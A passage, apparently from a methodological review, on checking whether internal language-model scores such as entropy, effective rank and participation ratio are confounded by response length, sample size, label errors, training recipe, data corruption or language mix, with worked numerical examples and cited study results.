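Researchers often measure a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens. The total entropy over an answer can only grow as the answer gets longer, since entropy is never negative. Attention entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention, and it can't exceed ln T when there are T tokens to attend to. The rank of a matrix with one row per token can't exceed the number of tokens.

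| Score | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summed entropy, at an average of 0.5 per token | 50 | 500 |
| Highest possible attention entropy of the last token | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Highest possible rank, at width 4,096 | 100 | 1,000 |

Dividing entropy by its maximum can make the score depend on text length even when the raw entropy doesn't. Suppose an attention head always spreads its attention equally over ten tokens. Its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, at any text length, but the divided score falls from 0.50 at 100 tokens to 0.33 at 1,000.

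### Sample size and the participation ratio

The participation ratio depends on the number of rows even when it is well below the limit set by rank. Suppose a matrix has n rows and d columns of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise distribution has the same variance in every direction, so the correct participation ratio is d.

In the numerator, the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the columns, about d, which is then squared. In the denominator, their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the covariance matrix. The d variances contribute about d to this sum, and the chance covariances that inflate similarity scores between wide networks contribute about d²/n. Here they make the score too low:

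participation ratio ≈ d² / (d + d²/n) = nd / (n + d)

With 1,000 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 91 from 100 tokens, 500 from 1,000 tokens and 909 from 10,000.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule. They treat both the inputs and the neurons as samples from larger populations, because neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a brain region. If P is the number of inputs, Q the number of neurons and γ the true dimensionality, then

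1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

They compare this to electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance has the most influence on the total. The rule assumes that all three numbers are large, and that the rows have similar lengths, as do the columns. In a language model, a researcher can read every dimension of the hidden state, so only the inputs are a sample. The rule then reduces to 1/n + 1/γ, where γ is the ratio that the same model would have with unlimited inputs. It gives these values for two imaginary models:

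| Number of inputs | Model with true ratio 50 | Model with true ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 167 |

With 50 inputs, a fourfold difference between the models shrinks to a 1.6-fold difference. The second model would also score 67 on a 100-token answer and 120 on a 300-token answer, with no change to the model itself.

### A correction for small samples

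Chun and colleagues propose a correction that starts by rewriting the denominator, the sum of squared eigenvalues, as the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows. With 100 rows there are 10,000 pairs, and 100 of them pair a row with itself.

In 1,000-dimensional noise, the dot product of a row with itself is about 1,000, and its square is about 1,000,000. For two different rows, the squared dot product averages 1,000. With 100 rows, the 100 self-pairs add 100 million to the total and the other 9,900 pairs add 9.9 million, so 1 per cent of the pairs account for 91 per cent of the sum. Averaging over only the other pairs gives a denominator of 1,000. The numerator stays at about 1,000,000, so the participation ratio comes out at 1,000, the correct value.

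Chun and colleagues apply the same idea to every term in the formula. Subtracting the column means brings in products of up to four rows, so the method needs at least four inputs. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased. On noisy synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

They also tested the corrected estimate on a Llama 3 base model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They took the hidden state of each sentence's last token, which has 4,096 dimensions, and computed the participation ratio from random subsets of the sentences. The standard estimate rose as they added sentences, while the corrected one barely changed. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the standard estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still showed the dimensionality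 rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Small samples may therefore be good enough for comparing layers of one model on the same sentences, even when the values are far off.

Nobody knows the true dimensionality of Llama 3's hidden states, so this test shows only that the estimate is stable. The correction assumes that the rows are independent draws. Separate sentences come close to that, but neighbouring tokens in a passage resemble each other, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 unrelated tokens, and the correction would be too small. The correction applies to the participation ratio, not to effective rank. Comparing effective ranks requires the same number of rows for every model or text.

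### Scores that are meant to flag wrong answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well effective rank detects false answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three standard question-answering datasets. Effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.76 on Llama and 0.80 on Mistral. Eigenscore, which uses eigenvalues to measure how consistent several sampled answers are, correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. On Mistral, with five example questions in the prompt, the average AUROC for detecting false answers was 0.697 for effective rank, 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.693 for the number of tokens in the answer.

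Two scores can reach the same AUROC by flagging different answers, so these figures don't prove that either score measures only length. A more direct test is to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, three recent reasoning models that write out a reasoning trace before they answer. It uses 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level science and olympiad mathematics. The median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

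For each model, benchmark and random seed, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses by token count into ten bins of equal size. They computed the AUROC within each bin and averaged the results.

| Score | How it works | AUROC | Change after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| TokUR | Adds noise to the weights and sums the resulting uncertainty over tokens | 0.696 | −0.094 |
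| Feature-Gaps | Compares hidden states under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.688 | −0.055 |
| Maximum entropy | Entropy at the most uncertain token | 0.677 | −0.050 |
| Predictive entropy | Average entropy per token | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| U-Lens | Average entropy times a reading from one hidden state | 0.711 | −0.018 |

After matching, length falls to 0.524, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because lengths still vary a little within each bin. TokUR scores 0.023 higher than predictive entropy before matching but 0.056 lower afterwards, even though it needs five passes through the model. TokUR depends so much on length because it sums over tokens. Maximum entropy also depends on length, because a longer response has more chances to contain one very uncertain token.

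Matching for length can raise a score as well as lower it. Braun and colleagues' own score, U-Lens, takes the hidden state at the point where the model finishes its reasoning and measures how closely it aligns with directions they derived from words for doubt and certainty. On Magistral, matching raised U-Lens's AUROC from 0.657 to 0.683, so differences in length had been hiding some of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

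### Errors in the correctness labels

All these comparisons need each answer to be labeled right or wrong, and the labels may also depend on length. Many studies assign them with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A long answer that contains the right name may be labeled wrong because its many other words lower the overlap score.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyse when such mistakes matter. The AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With imperfect labels, some of these pairs really contain two right answers, two wrong ones, or one of each in the wrong order. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, pairs of the same kind contribute 0.5 on average, and reversed pairs contribute 1 minus the true AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really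 are right, and b the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of scores stays the same. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate unbiased in this sense, because the mistakes don't favour one score over another.

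This argument fails if the mistakes are related to the score. For example, in a set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with half of each group long and half short, length carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling method marks 20 of the 50 long right answers as wrong, the answers labelled right are 50 short and 30 long, and those labelled wrong are 50 short and 70 long. Length then has an AUROC of 0.60, counting ties as half. If the 20 mistakes were split evenly between short and long answers, the AUROC would stay at 0.50.

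Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labelling answers. Length was competitive under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when other language models judged the answers. Those judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, effective rank on Mistral's answers to one dataset had an AUROC of 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.678 with labels from a language model.

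The same study repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding content. On that dataset, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. Using a language model as judge avoids most of this problem, but Santilli and colleagues warn that it may create another if the same model also produces the uncertainty score.

### Four ways to control for length

**Fixed-length truncation** computes the score from the same number of tokens in every text, for example the first 100. It removes the arithmetic effect completely, but the researcher has to drop any shorter text. The first 100 tokens may also contain a complete answer to an easy question but only a restatement of a hard one. Drawing 100 tokens at random from each text avoids this second problem for the participation ratio, but not for scores that depend on word order.

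**Matching in bins** makes no assumption about how the score changes with length, but it needs many responses. In a set of 1,000 responses with 80 per cent accuracy, each of ten bins contains about 20 wrong answers. The AUROC within one bin then has a standard error of about 0.07, so only the average over bins is precise enough to be useful. The AUROC is undefined in a bin with no wrong answers. Wider bins help with both problems but leave more variation in length within each bin.

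**Regression on length**, or detrending, removes the part of the score that length predicts, as partial correlation does for model size. It uses all the data, but the fitted curve must have the right shape. Researchers often fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of length. For the model with a true participation ratio of 200, the expected score rises by 100 between 100 and 1,000 tokens but by only 29 between 1,000 and 10,000, so a straight line would leave some of the length effect in the residuals.

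Regression can also control for other variables. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used it to compare the wording of right and wrong reasoning, controlling for log length, the model and the individual puzzle. On the H-ARC puzzles, wrong answers came with 0.435 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.69). On another set of tasks the estimate was 0.817, but the difference was not confirmed because the interval, −0.82 to 2.45, included zero.

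Adding **filler text** changes length while everything else stays the same. Braun and colleagues gave 24 easy questions, such as the colour of snow, to Gemma 4 and recorded its answers. They then inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) where the reasoning would go, and checked that the model would still give the same answer. The question, the answer and its correctness were fixed, so any steady change in a score had to come from the filler.

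Scores that sum over tokens, such as TokUR, rose as the filler grew. Averages such as predictive entropy fell, because the filler was counting, which is easy to predict. For example, 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 have a total entropy of 50. Adding 900 filler tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each raises the total to 59 but cuts the average to 0.059. Dividing by length therefore replaces one length effect with another. The hidden-state reading in U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off.

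The probability of the first token hardly changed, because the filler comes after it. But this score had an AUROC of only 0.533 on the benchmarks, so passing a filler test is no evidence that a score detects errors. Filler also differs from what models normally write, so a score could be sensitive to long strings of numbers but not to long arguments. Testing 24 questions on one model can't rule that out.

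### When length is evidence

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that length is often a real sign of uncertainty. Matching and regression both treat it as a nuisance. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion on ten datasets. The length of the reasoning trace predicted errors about as well as asking the model how confident it was, with average AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. For the larger models, putting the two measures on a common scale and adding them did best in 110 of 120 comparisons.

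The researchers considered two other explanations for why length predicts errors. The first is that hard questions require more steps. They sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, and found that length still predicted errors among problems of similar difficulty. The second is that GRPO, a common training method, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and with a version that corrects this. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after ordinary GRPO and 0.591 after the corrected version. The uneven penalty is therefore not necessary for the effect, although the effect was small in this experiment.

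Devic and colleagues instead point to "forking tokens", such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token entropy tends to be high and the text could continue in very different ways. In two of the 32-billion-parameter models, the number of these tokens had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with trace length. In one of these models, their count predicted errors slightly better than length did (average AUROC 0.738 against 0.728). On this account, an uncertain model explores more alternatives and so writes more. Comparing only traces of equal length would then remove part of the uncertainty the score should detect, just as controlling for model size can remove real differences in capacity.

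The correlation fits this account but doesn't establish it, because longer traces contain more of most words. All the models also came from the Qwen2.5 family, and Devic and colleagues found that length became a useful signal only after training for reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes that finding. On a set of mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in models with reasoning training and 0.878 in models without it. The highest value, 0.929, came from a model without it. The study suggests that the usefulness of length depends instead on whether the task produces answers of very different lengths. Length also carried over to other benchmarks worse than the other signals in the study, losing between 0.079 and 0.220 in AUROC across the eight models.

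Other scores also vary in how much they depend on length. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They tested for length effects on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked statements that a supplied text doesn't support. For Llama-2-13B, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of responses contained such a statement, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. As a predictor of such statements, token count had an AUROC of 0.75 overall but only 0.54 to 0.57 on average within the fifths.

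Part of this trend follows from the definition, because one unsupported statement makes the whole response count as a failure. If each sentence had an independent 2 per cent chance of being unsupported, 10 per cent of five-sentence responses would fail, compared with 33 per cent of twenty-sentence responses. The labels would be correct in both cases, so the difference would come from length rather than labelling mistakes.

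Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring dependence on length across their scores. On Mistral-7B, a score based on the probability of the whole response had an AUROC of at least 0.64 in all five length groups, even though every extra token lowers that probability. On both Llama models, it was near or below chance within the groups. A score based on attention weights improved from 0.50 in one group to 0.77 in another on Llama-2-13B, but showed no such trend on Mistral-7B. These results rule out length as a general explanation for uncertainty scores, but any particular score could still depend on it, so the check has to cover each combination of score, model and task.

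How to treat length depends on what is being claimed about the score. If the claim is that the score helps people find wrong answers, it can legitimately use information from length, and the unadjusted AUROC should appear beside the AUROC for token count. If the claim is that the score measures uncertainty in the model's internal state, the AUROC after matching on length is more relevant. Braun and colleagues report both the unadjusted and the matched AUROC.

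To help separate uncertainty from question difficulty, a researcher can also sample several responses to each question and compare right and wrong responses to the same question. Difficulty is then exactly equal, which isn't true of questions that merely share a difficulty rating. If the wrong responses are still longer, harder questions can't be the reason. The comparison works only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it can't test cases where the model makes the same mistake every time.

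## Testing whether the score tracks data quality or training recipe

Two models of the same size can score differently on the same texts because one had cleaner training data or because their training recipes differed. A recipe includes the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size (how many text sequences the model processes before each update) and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

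Bad training data can affect a score by changing the model's weights. Bad evaluation data, meaning the texts a researcher runs through the model to compute the score, changes the score without changing the model. Scores computed from hidden states are open to both problems, while scores computed from weights alone are open only to the first.

### Why public models could not settle the question

A language model's output matrix converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier studies linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance. Some attributed saturation, a drop in performance that occurs late in the training of small Pythia models, to low rank. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, point out that this evidence came almost entirely from the Pythia family.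 The earlier studies also did not vary the training settings systematically, so their results could not show whether low rank caused the decline or merely accompanied it.

Adding other public models would not have solved this. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that developers often keep their data mix secret and that many properties of models change together over time. Newer models have newer architectures, and their training data increasingly resembles benchmark tasks. A score that depended only on architecture could therefore correlate with benchmark results across public models.

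### Training 108 models to separate the causes

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their own models on the Pile, following the design of OLMo, an open language model. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. For each of six sizes, they ran five groups of experiments, each varying one part of the recipe around a shared baseline. Their list of settings includes the baseline in all five groups, so the 108 models cover 84 different combinations of size and recipe.

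They computed the effective rank of each output matrix as a percentage of its maximum. They also measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

| Change in recipe | Effective rank | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, from 32 to 512 sequences | Rises | Improves, then worsens |
| Lower weight decay | Falls substantially | Improves in the smallest models, varies in others |
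| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Improves in small models, worsens in large ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10 per cent of its peak, not near zero | Rises slightly | Worsens |
| More training tokens | Rises | Improves |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common words dominate the updates when batches are small, pushing many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text and preserve more directions, but beyond some size they stop improving the model. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the runs with more tokens also had larger batches, which alone could have raised the rank.

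Models with almost equal loss could have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Among the smallest models, with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

Across the whole set, effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.699 with loss, so models with higher effective rank tended to be better. After controlling for size and all the training settings, the correlation weakened to −0.130. A second analysis in the appendix gave −0.261. The same formula applied to the last layer's hidden states had a correlation of +0.773 with loss, so models with higher rank in that layer tended to be worse. That correlation also nearly disappeared when the settings were held constant, dropping to −0.122.

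As with model size, a low partial correlation shows only that effective rank adds little information if you already know the recipe. The table is better evidence against using effective rank to judge performance, because the batch-size and learning-rate experiments include cases where rank rises and loss gets worse.

To test the explanation for saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M, except that its attention and feed-forward steps ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia's loss got worse near the end of training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. Another OLMo model was trained on fewer tokens with small batches. Its rank gradually fell by a large amount, but its loss did not get worse, so a collapsed output matrix is not enough to cause saturation.

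All 108 models used the AdamW optimiser, but the choice of optimiser also affects effective rank. Muon, a newer alternative, spreads each update more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam at the same loss. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW collapses rank and still performs well.

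### The link with damage from quantisation

Effective rank was somewhat better at predicting how well models perform after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Its partial correlation with loss after quantisation was −0.210 on the Pile and −0.223 on computer code, both statistically significant. The clearest cases were the smallest models with low weight decay, which had good loss and very low rank before quantisation but degraded severely after it.

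This link is still weak. In the 75-million-parameter models the pattern was inconsistent, and adding effective rank to size, compute and token count explained at most 1.8 per cent more of the variance. Low weight decay also lets weights grow, which might make them harder to store accurately even if rank plays no part. The result is a reason to check a collapsed model carefully before compressing it, but effective rank cannot replace measuring the loss afterwards.

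### Corrupting the training data

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained two sizes of model on web text from C4. The effective rank barely changed. In the smallest model it was 50.1 per cent with C4 and 48.7 per cent with the Pile, and in the 28-million-parameter model it was 75.0 and 74.4 per cent. But both collections consist of ordinary text, so to find out whether a score responds to data quality, a researcher has to damage the data by a known amount.

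Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One experiment replaced 0 to 100 per cent of the training labels with random ones, in steps of 5 per cent. Another kept the labels clean and tried 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The table shows how much of the variation in test accuracy each score predicted for settings left out of the fit, where 1 is perfect.

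| Score | 21 levels of label noise | 180 recipes with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent of one layer's weights | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Overall size of all weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

The exponent is a single-layer measure related to the alpha score that Martin and Mahoney studied. In the first experiment only the noise varied, so any quantity that changed steadily with noise would have predicted accuracy. In the second, other factors affected accuracy, and the exponent predicted it poorly. The narrow range of accuracy, from 91.1 to 98.6 per cent, made prediction harder, but Loftus also found weak prediction on a set of colour photographs, where accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 78.8 per cent.

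Loftus therefore recommends the exponent for detecting bad labels, not for predicting accuracy in general. A detector calibrated on artificial noise also worked on photographs that people had mislabelled. Its error was 3 per cent when about 9 per cent of the labels were wrong, and 9 per cent when about 40 per cent were wrong.

Training on random labels can lower the score in one network and raise it in another. In the first layer of the digit network, effective rank was 0.61 of its maximum after training on correct labels and 0.47 after training on random ones. In a large layer near the end of an image network, it was 0.69 with correct labels and 0.93 with random ones.

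The score can also keep rising while performance falls as noise increases. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, trained image models on data with up to 30 per cent wrong labels or captions. They measured the entropy of the features' singular values, which is the logarithm of effective rank. Entropy kept rising with noise. When a new task's training and test images came from the same source, accuracy improved with 5 or 10 per cent noise and then fell, but when the test images came from a different source, it fell from the start. The extended version, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), reports the same accuracy pattern across architectures, training objectives and amounts of data.

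Text models need their own versions of these tests because most of their training data has no labels. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) isolates one kind of damage by repeating selected documents exactly during training. It cites earlier work in which repeating a small share of the data harmed performance, but the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of repetition. A study that compares only clean data with heavily duplicated data could miss this. Computing effective rank at every level of repetition would show whether the score changes with the loss.

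### Corrupting the evaluation data

If the model stays fixed, a change in its score must come from the evaluation data or the scoring procedure. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) describes a probe trained on a frozen image model's features, with wrong labels on 40 per cent of the training examples. The probe's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent when the labels were clean. Keeping only the features' strongest directions raised its accuracy to 85.0 per cent, so the features already contained the information the probe needed.

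Different kinds of bad text can change a score in opposite directions. Skean and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts with more and more repeated tokens, and prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. When they replaced tokens with random ones, entropy rose in the first few layers. If a researcher tested a mixture of both and averaged entropy over layers, the two effects could partly cancel.

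Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, varied the damage in steps. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. They estimate it from the distances between each point and its neighbours. In a cloud with d dimensions, the number of points within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so a point's fourth-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as its second. If that ratio is typically 1.07, d is about 10.

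The researchers cut the prompts to 1,024 tokens so that all had the same length, then split each prompt into blocks and shuffled the blocks. They repeated this with smaller and smaller blocks, going from 1,024 tokens (no shuffling) to 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1. Shuffling destroys grammar and meaning but keeps exactly the same tokens. In a test on one prompt with Llama 3 8B, the peak in intrinsic dimension across layers rose with the amount of shuffling. Across 2,244 prompts, complete shuffling also raised the average peak.

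*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found the opposite effect, with random text making the peak much smaller. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the earlier work used only the last token of each prompt and measured the spread across many prompts, whereas they used all the tokens in one prompt. The first score reflects how varied the prompts are, and the second reflects how closely the tokens within a prompt are related. Someone who predicts only that corruption should change intrinsic dimension could count either result as a success.

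### Differences between languages

Evaluation data can also mix groups that differ for reasons unrelated to the property of interest. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) asked whether a small model's hidden states could identify questions worth passing to a larger model. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The test set had 600 examples in each of 15 African languages.

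Ogunade first measured the share of each score's variance that lay between languages. This share is 1 if every sentence in a language gets the same score and the languages differ, and 0 if all the languages have the same average. Across three models, it was 0.48 to 0.58 for angular dispersion, which measures how much the token vectors in a sentence differ in direction, and 0.08 to 0.15 for effective rank.

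The next step was to correlate the scores with how much the larger model raised the probability of the right answer. All the correlations controlled for the number of tokens, how far the tokenizer split words, and the small model's confidence.

| Score | Share of variance between languages | Correlation, languages pooled | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 0.757 | +0.296 | +0.061 |
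| Effective rank, layer 12 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Pooling the languages made angular dispersion look almost five times as informative as it was within languages, and hid the link with effective rank. A researcher choosing between the two measures by their pooled correlations would have wrongly picked angular dispersion.

The remaining link was specific to that outcome. Effective rank had no significant correlation (−0.027) with whether the larger model changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. That change is what matters when deciding whether to pass a question to the larger model.

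Ogunade tested this use in the 11 languages where the small model did better than chance. The small model was right 42.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 57.7 per cent. When 60 per cent of questions went to the larger model, choosing them at random gave 51.9 per cent accuracy, choosing by the small model's confidence gave 54.3, and combining confidence with the hidden-state scores gave 54.5. None of these methods beat using the larger model for everything, even when 80 per cent of questions went to it. Choosing the 60 per cent perfectly would have given 68.8, because the small model is sometimes right where the larger one is wrong. The scores could still help someone who can't run the larger model on every question, but the gain over confidence alone was smaller than the variation between languages.

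Training and evaluation data can also overlap. Ogunade found that 1,047 of the benchmark's 1,050 English examples came word for word from XNLI, an older benchmark whose data developers had used to train the models. One model scored 100 per cent on the English test questions but only 52.3 per cent on the 15 African languages. Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili for this reason. If English had stayed in as the example of a language with good data, the models' earlier exposure to the questions would have looked like a benefit of data quality.

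### A factorial design

Kulkarni and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time. This shows the effect of each change near their baseline, but not whether larger batches have the same effect at a different weight decay. A factorial design can test this because it includes a model for every combination of settings. With two sizes, two levels of data quality, two batch sizes, two weight decays and three random seeds, it requires 48 runs.

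Suppose part of such an experiment gives these average effective ranks, as percentages of the maximum:

| Training data | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 80 |
| Half duplicated | 40 | 78 |

Duplication lowers the score by 10 points with small batches but by only 2 with large ones. The average effect of 6 points would hide this difference. Batch size has a much larger effect, so a model trained on duplicated data with large batches scores 28 points higher than one trained on clean data with small batches. The score might help detect duplication when the batch size is small and known, but it can't rank models by data quality if they were trained with different batch sizes.

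### A graded corruption test

Before running a corruption test, the researcher should write down the type of damage, its levels, the layer and the expected direction of change in the score. For intrinsic dimension within a prompt, the prediction might be "at layer 10, the score will rise at every step as we shuffle smaller blocks". The number of tokens should stay the same at every level.

Writing down the direction and layer in advance makes a positive result harder to get by luck. If the scores are pure noise, six levels have a 1 in 720 chance of coming out in the predicted order. Accepting a steady fall as well as a steady rise doubles that chance. Choosing the best of 32 layers as well raises it to about 8.5 per cent, if the layers are independent.

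The researcher should also measure performance at every level of corruption, since a score that tracks the amount of corruption may not track the harm it does. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, entropy kept rising as noise increased, although the noise first helped performance and then hurt it. Including a harmless change, such as different line breaks, also helps. If that changes the score as much as shuffling words does, the score isn't specific to quality.

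### Comparing only matched recipes

When training new models is too expensive, researchers can compare only models with the same recipe. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend this for geometric scores, and advise reporting task results alongside them. The models should have the same optimiser, batch size, weight decay, learning-rate schedule, number of tokens and training data. They should also match in whether they use the same matrix for input and output tokens. Sharing one matrix raised effective rank from 48.7 to 56.2 per cent in Kulkarni and colleagues' smallest model, while loss got slightly worse.

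Training models of different sizes at the same learning rate would put some at a disadvantage, because the best rate depends on size. Kulkarni and colleagues instead used an existing formula to set a rate for each size. Researchers comparing sizes can use the same rule to choose a setting for every model, even if the resulting values differ. If developers haven't published their training recipes, researchers can't match them and shouldn't treat a difference in effective rank between the developers' models as a difference in quality.

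### Cheaper substitutes for full training runs

Factorial experiments with the largest models would cost too much, so researchers use substitutes. König and colleagues classify these substitutes by the assumptions they require. The examples below apply their categories to internal scores.

| Substitute | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Train 48 small models instead of 48 large ones | The effect may change with size or recipe |
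| A cheaper treatment | Fine-tune a finished model on corrupted text instead of training it from scratch | Fine-tuning may have a different effect |
| Public models | Correlate scores with published training details | Other differences between models may explain the result |
| A single training run | Corrupt some documents and compare them with intact ones | Training on one document affects how the model handles others |

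Controlled experiments on small models can establish cause and effect at that size. The 108 models are small stand-ins for larger ones, but batch size affected effective rank less as they grew, so this effect may not carry over to larger models. König and colleagues stress that small models alone can't establish whether a result holds at a larger size.

Fine-tuning lets researchers test the large model itself, but it shows how the score responds to fine-tuning data, which may differ from how it responds to data in ordinary training. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning a model on the same examples several times exaggerates how much it would reveal after training on them once in the ordinary way. Similarly, a score might change when a model is fine-tuned on corrupted text but hardly change when the same text appears early in a long training run.

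A single run is enough to test scores that have a separate value for each document, such as prompt entropy. Testing the effective rank of the output matrix requires more than one run, because each run produces only one such matrix.

The most efficient way to test a claim about the output matrix of large models is probably to run a factorial experiment on small models, then train a few matched pairs of larger ones. The models in each pair would differ only in the factor that mattered most in the small models. If changing the batch size raises effective rank by 30 points in the small models and by 3 in the larger pairs, the researcher has to report the effect separately for each size.

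## Comparing the score with other measures

A score that passes the checks for size, length and training recipe could still depend on something nobody thought to control for. Comparing it with other measures can reveal this dependence even if its source remains unknown. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same property, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of different properties.

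A test can fail because it correlates too highly with something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task.

Convergence also requires substantially different methods. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between effective rank and the participation ratio of the same activations is therefore close to a reliability check. Agreement between effective rank and the number of facts a model can memorise would be much better evidence that both measure capacity.

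### A matrix for capacity, stability and control

Every score reflects both a property and a procedure for measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher needs at least two properties and two methods, and has to measure each property by each method. Here is one way to do that for the three properties in the earlier examples:

| Property | From activations | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Effective rank of the hidden states | Number of invented facts the model can memorise in fine-tuning |
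| Stability | Agreement between pairwise similarities before and after fine-tuning | Share of answers that stay the same after fine-tuning |
| Control | Separation of two groups of prompts along a steering direction | Share of prompts where steering changes the output as intended |

The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlations between all six measures across a set of models. In this invented example, A stands for activations and B for behaviour, and the diagonal shows each measure's reliability.

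| | Capacity A | Stability A | Control A | Capacity B | Stability B | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity A | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Stability A | 0.70 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Control A | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.85) | | | |
| Capacity B | **0.35** | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | |
| Stability B | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.20 | 0.70 | (0.85) | |
| Control B | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

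Campbell and Fiske apply four checks. First, the bold values, which are correlations between two methods' measures of the same property, should be clearly above zero. Second, they should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither property nor method, and here 0.35 exceeds 0.20. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. The scores fail this check, because 0.35 is only half of 0.70. Fourth, the properties should be related in the same way whichever method is used, which is trivially true in this example.

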